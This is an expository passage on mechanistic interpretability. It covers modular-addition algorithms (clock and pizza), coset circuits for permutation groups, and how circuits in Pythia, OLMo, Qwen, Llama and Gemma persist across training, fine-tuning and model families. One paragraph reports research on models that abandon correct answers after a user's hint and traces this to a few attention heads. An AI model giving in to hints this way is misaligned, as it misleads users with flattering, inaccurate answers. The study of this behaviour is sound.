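### Clock or pizza?

Nanda and colleagues studied a single transformer. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of one-layer transformer on addition modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, and the other gave every position the same fixed attention. Both learned the task perfectly and arranged the numbers in circles, but Zhong and colleagues concluded that they used different algorithms.

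The rotation algorithm is called the clock. It has to multiply terms from a by terms from b. Attention can do this because a head multiplies what it copies by an attention fraction that depends on the input. Fixed attention can't. The alternative algorithm, called the pizza, starts from the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle.

With p = 7 and k = 1, the midpoint of 5 and 4, whose sum is 2 modulo 7, lies 0.90 from the centre, at 231.4 degrees. The pair 1 and 1 also has the sum 2, and its midpoint lies in the opposite direction, at 51.4 degrees. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre, so the network only has to determine which line a midpoint is on. This requires treating opposite directions alike. An absolute value does this, and ReLU units can easily compute absolute values.

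The two algorithms produce different logits:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the pizza depends on how far apart the two inputs are. It is 0.90 for 5 and 4. The inputs 6 and 3 have the same sum, but they lie almost opposite each other, so their midpoint is close to the centre and the factor is only 0.22. A single pizza is therefore unreliable on some inputs, so networks run several in parallel. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in the fixed-attention network, its accuracy was 32.8%, and when they kept three it was 91.4%. The network with ordinary attention reached 100% with three. In the fixed-attention network, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the logits from a single circle, compared with 75% for the clock formula.

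Zhong and colleagues then trained networks with varying mixes of the two kinds of attention. As the share of ordinary attention increased, the networks switched fairly sharply from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm, and wider networks switched at a higher share. Many networks used neither algorithm. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers, and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers, passed the researchers' strict test for circular embeddings. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve, and Zhong and colleagues left these for later analysis.

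In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute that the clock and the pizza are separate algorithms. They downloaded one network of each kind from the earlier study and examined the inputs to all the neurons that shared a frequency. If the clock were correct, these inputs should trace a circle, but in both networks they filled a flat disc, as the pizza predicts. Two dimensions explained more than 99% of the inputs' variation.

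Their explanation is that the input to a first-layer neuron is close to

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ′)

where the phases φ and φ′ belong to that neuron. If the two phases are equal in every neuron, the inputs must form a disc. If they vary independently, the inputs form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Across hundreds of trained networks, the phases were nearly always close to equal with either kind of attention. Only a network that received a and b side by side, instead of added together, formed a torus. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

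The remaining difference is in the logits, which Zhong and colleagues found to depend strongly on a − b in their example pizza network and only weakly in their example clock network. But if the neurons of both networks start from the same disc, this may be a difference of degree within a single mechanism.

### From clock arithmetic to permutations

Modular addition is the simplest example of a group, a set of operations that one can combine and undo. Another group is S₅, the 120 ways to rearrange five objects, where the order of two rearrangements can affect the result. Chughtai and colleagues trained small networks to combine elements of seven groups and proposed one algorithm for all of them.

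It relies on representations in the mathematical sense. A representation ρ assigns a matrix to each element of the group, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined element: ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). Every group has a finite set of irreducible representations, which cannot be split into smaller ones. For modular addition these matrices are rotations, one set for each frequency, so the algorithm of Nanda and colleagues is a special case. The general logit for c is

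tr(ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c⁻¹))

where c⁻¹ undoes c and the trace, tr, adds up the diagonal of the matrix. The trace is largest when c = ab, since the three matrices then multiply to the identity.

In the main S₅ network, two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. One was the sign, a single number that records whether a rearrangement takes an odd or even number of swaps. The other was the four-dimensional "standard" representation. Restricted and excluded loss showed the same phases of training as in modular addition. The network learned the sign at around epoch 250 and the standard representation at around epoch 50,000.

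Across 50 random seeds, most networks learned two representations and some learned more, but which ones they learned varied. They usually learned the sign representation first. They learned the standard representation much more often than another of the same size, and never learned the largest one. Chughtai and colleagues took this as evidence for only the weak form of universality, in which networks learn circuits from the same family but not necessarily the same ones.

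But Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) questioned this description of the family in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*. They repeated the experiment on S₅ with the same architecture and found no evidence that the neurons multiplied matrices, except for the sign. They argued that the networks use cosets. In S₅, one coset contains all the rearrangements that send object 1 to position 5.

A typical neuron tests whether the answer belongs to a coset like this one. It assigns each of the two inputs a value of 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on the input's coset. The two values cancel exactly when the combined rearrangement sends object 1 to position 5. If they don't cancel, either this neuron or a partner with the opposite signs becomes active, which counts against any answer that sends object 1 to position 5. Twenty-five such tests, one for each pairing of object and position, are enough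 to identify any rearrangement.

In 126 of 128 trained networks, Stander and colleagues could remove every neuron that did not fit the coset pattern without changing the accuracy. Replacing ReLU with an absolute value, which should make each test more precise, lowered the loss. They also explained that the logits had matched the traces so well because the number of cosets that ab and c share correlates with the trace. A network that counts shared cosets will therefore look as if it is multiplying matrices.

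Wu and colleagues found that each side had identified part of the structure. The standard representation acts on five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, and its matrices simply rearrange them. The weights of a typical neuron depend on an input x through

f(x) = aᵀ ρ(x) b

where b is one of the five vectors and a is a fixed direction. This is a combination of the entries of ρ(x), as Chughtai and colleagues had observed. It also has the same value for every x that moves b to the same place, and those x form a coset. Wu and colleagues proved that any function with both properties must have this form. Their account also explains why networks prefer the standard representation. A complete circuit for it needs at least 25 neurons, while one for its rival of the same size needs 100.

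Wu and colleagues tested the account more strictly than earlier studies had. They wrote a program that uses the explanation to build an idealised network, calculates the most the real network could differ from it, and derives a guaranteed minimum accuracy. A good explanation should make it possible to guarantee high accuracy in less time than checking every input would take. The program took about a third of that time and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks. It guaranteed nothing for roughly half, many of which departed from the explanation. A similar program based only on cosets guaranteed nothing for any network, though they acknowledge that they may have made it too pessimistic.

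Wu and colleagues also repeated the interventions of Stander and colleagues on a network that the coset account could not describe, and the results again favored the account. So the interventions could have refuted the account, but their results support it only weakly. Although every input can be checked, Wu and colleagues claim to understand only about half of their networks.

### Universality depends on the level of description

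In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) try to describe modular addition and permutations in the same way, again using cosets. In modular addition, a coset is a set of equally spaced numbers. Modulo 6, for example, {0, 3}, {1, 4} and {2, 5} are cosets. The Chinese remainder theorem shows how to find a number from the cosets it belongs to. If c leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, then c must be 10 modulo 91, because 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that satisfies both conditions.

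A prime modulus has no cosets of this kind, so McCracken and colleagues define approximate ones. Modulo 7, for example, the cosine at frequency k = 2 is positive only for 0, 3 and 4, which are neighbours on the circle for that frequency, where each step adds 4. The researchers prove that a first-layer neuron of this sinusoidal form is active only on an approximate coset containing the right answer. Neurons at other frequencies narrow the answer down further, as in the Chinese remainder theorem.

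Their theory predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. The frequency counts in clock, pizza and plain MLP networks fitted logarithmic curves well over a wide range of moduli. With a modulus of 66, which has exact cosets, the networks learned the frequencies that produce them more often than others. McCracken and colleagues conjecture that networks use exact or approximate cosets for every group, but they did not test the groups between modular addition and permutations. They also cannot explain why one-layer networks without learned embeddings use every frequency instead of a few.

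The dispute about universality is therefore partly about which details count. Two networks trained from different seeds usually have different frequencies, so strictly they do not have the same circuit. They do match under the broader description "sinusoidal neurons that select approximate cosets", which leaves open the frequencies, the phases and the method of combining the inputs. This description is useful because a researcher who knows it can start analysing a new network with a Fourier transform. But it is not enough to predict which inputs the network is likely to get wrong. In a network that uses the pizza algorithm, these are pairs of numbers on opposite sides of a circle, and finding them requires knowing the network's particular frequencies.

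### Number representations in language models

Pretrained language models also represent numbers with sinusoidal features. *Close enough?* (2026), a study of multiplication errors, summarises the evidence. Zhou and colleagues found them in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Phi-2 in 2024. The models' MLP layers used low frequencies to approximate the size of an answer, while their attention layers used high frequencies for modular arithmetic. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Kantamneni and Tegmark found that models place numbers on a helix, a curve that circles around an axis while moving along it. To add a and b, a model combines their helices into one for a + b, much as the small networks combine two angles.

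Ordinary addition, however, has no modulus. A circle with a period of 10 would not distinguish 12 from 112, so a language model also has to represent size. It has to carry digits too, and the small networks have no corresponding mechanism. *Close enough?* reports that errors in ten-digit addition tend to be off by one, because noise pushes an internal carry signal over a digit boundary.

Language models may use periods that differ from the problem's modulus. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) examines how a Llama model handles concepts that repeat in a cycle, such as months. A small network trained on addition modulo 12 would arrange its inputs in circles of 12. In Llama, however, probes (simple models that predict a property from activations) trained on ordinary addition found features with periods of 2, 5 and 10. Changing these features to encode a different number also steered the model's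 answers to the cyclic questions. Llama appears to reuse base-ten addition instead of learning a separate circle for each cycle.

*Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that in models trained on addition from scratch, the waves depended on how the tokenizer divided up the numbers. When an answer covers several tokens, the model has to compute each one as a sum modulo 1,000, and circular representations appear. Several strategies work when the whole answer fits in one token, and which representation the model learns depends on the optimizer, the procedure that updates the weights during training.

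## Task circuits in the Pythia models across training and size

Researchers can test a network that adds modulo 113 on every possible input. A language model has too many inputs for that, so they have to choose a narrow task, but they can study it at many checkpoints and in models of several sizes. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) did this for four tasks in the Pythia models. In the task they examined most closely, the algorithm stayed the same while the heads that carried it out changed.

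### The Pythia suite

Stella Biderman and colleagues released Pythia in 2023. The models that Tigges and colleagues used range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and all learned from the same dataset, the Pile. Each model has 154 public checkpoints. Eleven cover the start of training (steps 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512), and the rest come every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000. Each step processes 2.1 million tokens, so a full run covers about 300 billion.

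Outside researchers can study how a circuit forms only if the developer publishes checkpoints like these. Barez and colleagues distinguish between using them to explain how mechanisms form, change and disappear, and using those changes as a tool, for example to decide between competing explanations of a finished model. Tigges and colleagues also had a practical motive, because companies often continue to train the models they deploy, and a circuit found at the end of pretraining might not survive the additional training.

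### The indirect-object circuit

Indirect object identification is the best-studied of the four tasks. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should predict "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, worked out how GPT-2 small does this. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time. The average difference was 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the other.

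The circuit has 26 attention heads. Its core is the three-step chain described earlier. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads signal that the name is a repeat. At the last word, inhibition heads pass this signal into the queries of the name-mover heads, which then copy "Mary".

The circuit also includes previous-token heads and induction heads, which detect the repeated name by a second route, and the backup heads mentioned earlier. Negative name movers lower the logit of the correct name, which Wang and colleagues suggest may limit the loss when the model is wrong.

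Wang and colleagues traced the circuit backwards from the logits with path patching, a form of activation patching that changes a head's output only along its direct routes to chosen later components. They also checked the name movers' weights by multiplying the vector for a name by a head's OV matrix and then by the unembedding matrix, as if the head attended only to that name. For all three name movers, the name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. However, the circuit failed their hardest tests of whether it contained everything the model used.

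### Extracting circuits at every checkpoint

Tigges and colleagues added three tasks that earlier researchers had also studied in other models.

| Task | Example | Correct continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Gendered pronoun | So Paul is such a good cook, isn't | "he", not "she" |
| Greater-than | The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17 | any number above 32 |
| Subject–verb agreement | The keys on the cabinet | "are", not "is" |

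A model's score on the indirect-object and pronoun tasks is the difference between two logits. The other two tasks have several right answers, so their scores use probabilities. In the greater-than example, the score is the total probability of 33 to 99 minus the total probability of 00 to 32.

Each example has a corrupted version that reverses the answer, such as the same sentence with Mary giving the drink. A circuit here is a set of connections between heads and MLP layers. Patching every connection separately at every checkpoint would have taken too long, so Tigges and colleagues used gradients to estimate how much the loss would change if each connection carried its corrupted value. They then looked for the smallest set of top-scoring connections, up to 5% of the total, that kept at least 80% of the model's performance when all other connections were corrupted. They did this for models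 up to 2.8 billion parameters and measured only behaviour in the 6.9 and 12 billion models.

### When the abilities and their heads appear

On all four tasks, every model but the smallest reached about the same final performance. Beyond a certain size, larger models did not learn faster. On the indirect-object task, the models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned fastest, while the 6.9 billion and 12 billion models had learning curves more like the 160 million model's.

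The heads behind the abilities also appeared at similar times. In most models, induction heads emerged soon after 2 billion tokens, as Olsson and colleagues had found, and the greater-than ability followed immediately. Successor heads, which promote "12" after "11" or "Friday" after "Thursday", emerged at about the same time. Name-mover heads appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, during or just before the rise in indirect-object performance. These timings are rough because Pythia has only three or four checkpoints in that range.

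Tigges and colleagues suggest that models learn tasks in order of how often the training data requires them. If so, every Pythia model would learn a given task at about the same point in training, since they all saw the same data.

### Heads change while the algorithm stays

Heads did not always keep their roles. In Pythia-160m, one head became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. The model's main successor head lost that function towards the end of training, just as another head gained it. Performance on the tasks stayed roughly level.

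To find out whether the algorithm had also changed, Tigges and colleagues first worked out the indirect-object circuit at the end of training. It had the same three steps as in GPT-2, but the last step differed in one way. Pythia has copy-suppression heads, which lower the logit of a word the model is about to predict if that word has already occurred. Such heads work against the right answer in GPT-2, but in Pythia they help because they respond mostly to the name that occurs twice.

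For each step, they then calculated

importance = (effect of ablating the identified heads) / (effect of ablating all heads that could act at that step)

They computed this for models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. For the smallest model they used every checkpoint after the circuit had formed, and for the others about a third of those checkpoints. The ratios stayed steady even when individual heads changed roles. Most were above 50%, and the ratio for the last step was above 70%. The circuits were also similar across sizes, although only the models larger than Pythia-160m used duplicate-token heads.

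This is good evidence that heads of the same types kept producing most of the effect, but weaker evidence that the whole algorithm stayed the same. At a ratio of 50%, unclassified heads account for half the effect. The test for the first step was also lenient, since a head qualified if its induction or duplicate-token score was above average.

The list of components was less stable than the ratios. Tigges and colleagues compared circuits from different checkpoints by dividing the number of components the circuits shared by the number found in at least one of them. Larger models had steadier circuits, but the pronoun circuit changed considerably even late in training. Larger models also had larger circuits, because more heads performed the same role. The correlation between model size and average circuit size was 0.6 to 0.9, depending on the task, though it was calculated from at most six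 model sizes. Within a single training run, circuit size sometimes held steady and sometimes fluctuated, with no clear pattern.

### Other tasks and other seeds

Tigges and colleagues note that they studied only one model family, whose members share an architecture and training setup, and only tasks simple enough for small models. Harder tasks may allow more than one algorithm. The researchers followed the algorithm over training for only one of the four tasks, with one training run per model size. Others have since compared Pythia with Qwen, a different family, and several studies have looked more closely at Pythia itself.

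*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) traces the circuit for subject–verb agreement through training. In Pythia-1b, two heads in layer 15 performed almost all of the task early on. By step 18,000, or about 38 billion tokens, a head in layer 13 had become the most important, and it remained so until training ended. None of the models examined had the same top three heads at step 2,000 as at step 143,000. Only a few heads were important at any point, so the task did not spread across the network as the top heads changed.

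Separate training runs can differ even more. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 runs to the suite, giving ten seeds at each of five sizes, and reports that training is largely stable across them, with some exceptions. Individual heads are less consistent. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) compares ten runs of Pythia-160m that ended with similar abilities. The best single head carried the answer on 99.4% of prompts in one run, but on only 23.6% in another. The number of heads needed also changed during training. The smallest sufficient set found by a search changed size in 106 of 161 pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, although accuracy within each pair differed by less than two percentage points.

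Timing seems to be more regular. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) examines how models use context to distinguish the senses of a word, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". According to Trott's *How a model got its weights*, models began to separate the senses at around 2 billion tokens, and some heads in Pythia-14m began to attend from "lamb" to "marinated" at the same time. Ablating these heads impaired performance from then on but had no effect before. Ablation did less damage in larger models because other heads did similar work. The layers containing the most important heads varied across seeds.

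### Factual recall in OLMo

In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) studied factual recall in OLMo-7B, a model outside the Pythia family. They used prompts such as "Canada has the capital city of", covering 160 facts. They tested 40 snapshots from 20 to 838 billion training tokens, plus the final model, which was trained on 2.7 trillion. Accuracy first reached 80% at 104 billion tokens for answers that were places or similar categories, but only at 293 billion for people's names.

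At each snapshot they traced contributions backwards from the predicted token, kept the components above a threshold, and grouped the heads by where these contributed. General heads contributed throughout the sentence, while others contributed only to the answers for one type of fact or, in the case of answer-specific heads, to a single answer. The number of active heads rose from 113 to 423, out of 1,024. From one snapshot to the next, 95% of general heads kept their role, compared with 48% of answer-specific heads. Of the answer-specific heads found in either the last snapshot or the final model, only a fifth were in both, though nearly 2 trillion tokens of training separate the two.

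The MLP layers looked much steadier, but Hakimi and colleagues warn that their method may exaggerate this. They treated each layer as one unit, and a unit with many neurons is likely to contribute to almost everything.

As in Pythia, heads started and stopped contributing while the model kept its ability. But the roles in this study describe where a head contributes, not what it computes, and Hakimi and colleagues did not ablate the heads. The study therefore cannot establish whether OLMo kept the same algorithm for recalling facts. They also could not apply the method to Pythia for comparison, because it does not work on models that compute attention and MLP layers in parallel.

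### What further training does to a circuit

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, more specific dataset. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, tested how it affects a circuit in Llama-7B. In the task, the model reads which object is in each of seven boxes and then completes a sentence such as "Box F contains the".

Prakash and colleagues' circuit has 72 heads. One group collects information about the position of the matching box in the list, two more pass this information to the last word, and a final group uses it to attend to the right object and copy it. They then tested the same heads in three fine-tuned versions of the model, replacing the output of every other head with its average.

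| Model | Fine-tuning data | Accuracy of whole model | Accuracy of Llama-7B's circuit alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | none | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | user conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic | 82% | 72% |

The original circuit still worked in every version, and in the two arithmetic models it worked better than the whole of Llama-7B, but it did not account for all of their improvement. A new search in the arithmetic models found circuits of 175 heads, which contained roughly all of the original circuit. Copying activations from the fine-tuned models into Llama-7B also improved its performance, and Prakash and colleagues traced most of the gain to better handling of the position information. So fine-tuning on arithmetic had strengthened an existing circuit and added heads to it.

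Later stages of pretraining can have less uniform effects across tasks. Li and Subramani found that when OLMo-2-1B moved to a final phase of curated data, the share of components that recurred across prompts on the indirect-object task fell from 19–26%, its range over most of the earlier training, to 7%. On a colour-copying task, the share rose to 30–33% as accuracy rose from 38% to 98%.

Many models also go through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers it produces itself. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) studied models that abandon a correct answer after a hint such as "I think the answer is B". In three models, resetting the outputs of eight heads to their values without the hint reversed 69 to 92% of these changes, while resetting random sets of eight reversed at most 8%. The heads already existed before fine-tuning, and copying their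 query and output weights from the pretrained model into the tuned one barely changed how often it gave in to hints.

The final reinforcement-learning stage increased the influence of hints in 12 of 13 comparisons with the stage before it. Gupta and colleagues looked for the source of this change by swapping the attention patterns of six middle layers between the two checkpoints. In two models, the swap moved each checkpoint 61 to 73% of the way to the other's level of hint influence. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to have changed how strongly the models used an existing circuit. This finding concerns multiple-choice questions, and the circuit had only a modest role when models answered in free form.

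In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) argue that reinforcement learning preserves circuits better than supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers. In a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, the circuit for answering science questions contained 297 of 576 heads. Reinforcement learning kept 68% of these heads in the circuit, compared with 52% for supervised fine-tuning.

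But when a circuit includes half the heads in a model, much of the overlap is due to chance. Random sets as large as the two new circuits would contain 46% and 51% of the original heads. It is also unclear where reinforcement learning started. According to the methods section, it started from the fine-tuned model, in which case it restored lost heads instead of preserving them, but the results section describes both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as starting from the original circuit.

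### Why rare tasks may differ in larger models

If circuits in small and large models are alike, researchers can study the small ones, which is much cheaper. But this works only for tasks that small models learn. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, explain why there may be others. They start from a standard formula for the loss of a model with N parameters and D training tokens:

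L(N, D) = L₀ + A/N^α + B/D^β

With unlimited data the last term vanishes, but A/N^α remains and limits how low the small model's loss can go. A sufficiently larger model can reach a lower loss than that with finite data, so it must have learned something the small one never will.

Huang and colleagues analysed simple networks that learn a mixture of tasks, each made up of several features. They proved that the best network of width N keeps the N features with the highest utility. A feature's utility is the frequency of its task multiplied by the feature's importance within that task.

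Suppose one task makes up 95% of the data and another 5%, and that in both tasks the features have importance 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The common task's first four features have utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11 and 0.06, while the rare task's first feature has a utility of only 0.05. A network of width four therefore learns nothing about the rare task, even though it could easily represent that task. A network of width five also learns the rare task's first feature.

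During training, interference from common tasks keeps a small network from learning rare ones. The network learns a little from each rare example, but updates for the common tasks overwrite it before the next one appears. A wide network has already learned the common tasks well, so their updates are weak and what it learns about rare tasks accumulates.

Huang and colleagues tested this by training OLMo models of 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with two artificial tasks, modular addition and comparing tokens. Only the larger models learned the tasks when examples were rare. On modular addition, only larger models that saw enough examples showed grokking, and high test accuracy came with the sinusoidal features known from small networks. Updates from ordinary text often happened to point along the direction for the comparison task in a 20-million-parameter model, but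 were almost unrelated to it in a 1-billion-parameter model. Huang and colleagues did not test larger or more heavily trained models, and they present their account as one of several reasons why size helps.

These results are compatible with those from Pythia. Repeated names and subject-verb agreement are common in text, so models of most sizes learn to handle them at about the same point in training. But a small model may have no circuit for a rare task that a large model can perform.

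### The case for studying training itself

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that a science of AI should explain why training produces a behaviour, instead of describing finished models and correcting their faults afterwards. They use Pythia as an example. They think a statement such as "neuron 347 in layer 8 detects indirect objects" is at the wrong level, because the components involved change while the broader mechanism remains. They argue that a theory should describe what stays the same across checkpoints and seeds. They describe the changes that Tigges and colleagues found as changes in neurons, but that study tracked heads and whole MLP layers.

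They propose to judge progress by three abilities: predicting a model's properties from its training setup, correcting a training run that is going wrong, and designing training to produce chosen properties. Researchers can already predict loss fairly well from a model's size and compute budget, but they can seldom predict anything about its mechanisms. The Pythia results suggest that name mover heads in another Pythia model would appear within roughly the first 10 billion tokens, but give no way to predict which heads these would be.

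Some researchers object that experimenting and fixing problems later is enough as long as models keep improving, or that networks are too complex for a useful theory. Biderman and colleagues reply that success at one scale gives little guidance about the next, and that even approximate theories can guide experiments.

Studying training can also correct misunderstandings of the finished model. Researchers found that neurons that respond to a single class of image, once considered a promising way to understand image classifiers, harmed performance. Later work explained these neurons as leftovers from early training. Access to training also allows stronger tests of cause and effect. In one study that Biderman and colleagues cite, language models suddenly developed an internal representation of syntax shortly before their grammar improved. The researchers changed when the representation formed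 and confirmed that it led to the improvement.

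## Testing whether different model families use the same circuit

The Pythia models' circuits may be so alike because the models share an architecture and a training set, so comparing separate model families is a harder test of universality. In *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) looked for the same number-comparison circuit in six models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families.

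### Comparing numbers in six models

The prompts have the form "Is 1987 > 1923? Answer:", and the model should continue with "Yes" or "No". All six models answered at least 98% of 1,000 random four-digit comparisons correctly.

Swapping the two numbers gives a corrupted prompt with the opposite answer. Bhardia and colleagues ran each model on the corrupted prompt, copied in one component's activation from the clean prompt, and calculated

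recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

where each term is the logit of the clean prompt's answer minus the logit of the other answer. If the clean difference is 4, the corrupted difference is −4 and the patch raises it to −1, the recovery is 3/8, or about 0.38.

In Qwen2.5-3B, two heads in layer 24 recovered 0.37 and 0.20, while the next best head recovered 0.07. To find out what these heads add, the researchers used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Along the top two directions, "Yes" and "No" prompts did not separate in the residual stream entering layer 24, but they did in both heads' outputs and in the stream entering layer 25. Adding a multiple of the main direction to either head's output shifted the model's preference roughly in proportion to the multiple and often reversed its answer.

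Path patching showed that one head in layer 20 was the strongest input to both of these heads. One of the two contributed most to a neuron that promotes "Yes", and the other to a neuron that promotes "No". Qwen3-1.7B had a similar layout, with a head in layer 15 feeding two heads in layer 17.

The table gives the recovery for the two strongest heads in each model, and the first layer whose input separated the two answers.

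| Model | Layers | Strongest head | Second head | Answers separate by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28 | 0.32 | 0.28 | layer 18 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 0.37 | 0.20 | layer 25 |
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 0.33 | 0.17 | layer 23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 0.22 | 0.13 | layer 19 |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 0.23 | 0.09 | layer 13 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42 | 0.08 | 0.07 | layer 18 (partly) |

The answers separate about two thirds of the way through the Qwen models, but only about two fifths of the way through the Llama and Gemma models. In Llama and Gemma they separate before the layer with the strongest head, so that head probably passes on or amplifies an existing signal. Bhardia and colleagues conclude that the Qwen family has a consistent, localised circuit and that the other two models spread the computation over many heads. In all six models, patching the first digit of either number changed the output.

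The evidence that Qwen models share a circuit is stronger for where the signal appears than for how the heads are connected. The two-branch layout is clear only in the two smallest models. In Qwen3-4B, a single head dominates, and the strongest reported connection has an effect of less than 0.02.

The evidence that Llama spreads the computation out is also weak. Its strongest head recovered 0.23 and the next one 0.09, a wider gap than in Qwen2.5-7B. Llama differs in its earlier signal, but principal component analysis can miss a signal outside the directions of greatest variation. The Llama and Gemma models are also the two largest, and both are instruction-tuned, so family is not the only difference. Bhardia and colleagues show that the Qwen circuit does not carry over to these two models, but they did not trace connections in them and do not show what the models do instead.

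### Does grouped-query attention concentrate circuits?

Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, compared Pythia with Qwen2.5 and proposed that the type of attention determines how concentrated a circuit is. Pythia uses standard multi-head attention, in which every head has its own queries, keys and values. Qwen2.5 uses grouped-query attention. Its heads form groups of r, and each head has its own queries but shares one set of keys and values, called a KV head, with the rest of its group. Head i computes

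softmax(Qᵢ K_gᵀ / √d) V_g, where g = ⌊i/r⌋

Here d is the size of a head and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. A model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens while it generates text, and sharing them between query heads makes the store r times smaller. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, each layer has 12 query heads but two KV heads, so heads 0 to 5 copy from one set of values and heads 6 to 11 from another.

Venkatesh ablated heads in order of importance and counted how many it took to remove 80% of a model's performance. For factual recall, the table is based on facts that all the tested models in a family could recall.

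| Model | Indirect object | Repeated random tokens | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | over 20 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The two families' counts are in different units, which may exaggerate the contrast between them. Ablating one head in Qwen2.5 removes the values its whole group uses, which disables six or seven query heads at once. The five most important heads for the indirect-object task in Qwen2.5-1.5B were heads 6 to 10 of layer 0, which all belong to one group.

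Counting query heads removes most of the contrast between Pythia and Qwen2.5. On the indirect-object task, Pythia needed two to five and Qwen2.5 needed six or seven. On repeated tokens, six ablations in the larger Qwen2.5 models could disable up to 36 or 42 query heads, more than the 22 or 28 that the larger Pythia models needed. Only factual recall still looks much more concentrated in Qwen2.5, and that result depends on which facts are tested. When Venkatesh tested Pythia-6.9B on all the facts it knew, four ablations were enough. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the results table lists one ablation but the text lists eight.

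A component can also be necessary without being part of a circuit for the task. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the same KV head in layer 0 was the most important one for both names and facts. A group of heads at the start of a network may do basic processing that every task needs. Venkatesh's control of ablating other heads shows that this group is unusually important, but not that it is specific to these tasks.

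Even if the families do differ in how concentrated their circuits are, that would not show that grouped-query attention is the cause. Venkatesh acknowledges that the families also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe, and that isolating the cause would require matched models trained with and without grouped-query attention. Llama 3 and Gemma 2 also use grouped-query attention, but Bhardia and colleagues found no dominant head in Gemma, so grouped-query attention alone is not enough to concentrate a circuit.

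Language models with very different architectures can use mostly the same algorithm. Mamba has no attention heads and instead carries information forward in a fixed-size state that it updates at every token. *Towards Universality* (2024) reports that Mamba continues repeated sequences using a mechanism similar to the transformer's induction circuit, with slight differences in implementation.

*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) compares models with about a billion active parameters and finds that specific circuits do not transfer between architectures. It suggests looking for regularities within a class of models instead. One candidate is that circuits for combined tasks in mixture-of-experts models are built on previous-token heads, but the evidence so far comes from one such model, OLMoE.

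### How edge attribution patching works

Most automated comparisons use gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection, as Tigges and colleagues did for Pythia. The usual method is edge attribution patching or a variant of it. An edge runs from the output of one component, u, to the input of a later one, v. Patching the edge means giving v the output that u produces on the corrupted prompt while v's other inputs stay the same. The method estimates how much this would change a score m, such as a logit difference:

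Δm ≈ (a_u,corrupted − a_u,clean)ᵀ ∂m/∂x_v

Here a_u is the output of u, x_v is the input of v, and the gradient ∂m/∂x_v is the rate at which the score m changes with that input. An edge scores highly only if u's output differs between the prompts and the model's answer is sensitive to the difference. In an example from *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), many neurons may respond differently to "key" and "keys" without affecting the choice of verb.

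*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) explains that the whole calculation takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many edges there are. A variant that scores components instead of edges takes similarly little compute. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit paper, reports that this variant took 86 to 366 seconds per run on models from six families.

The estimate assumes that the score changes linearly, so it can be badly wrong when the score doesn't. Suppose the score is the ReLU of a single number that is −1 on the clean prompt and 3 on the corrupted one. The true change is 3, but the gradient at −1 is zero, so the estimated change is zero. A refinement called EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients) averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs. In this example, the gradient is 1 for three quarters of the way from −1 to 3, so the estimate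 becomes 4 × 0.75 = 3.

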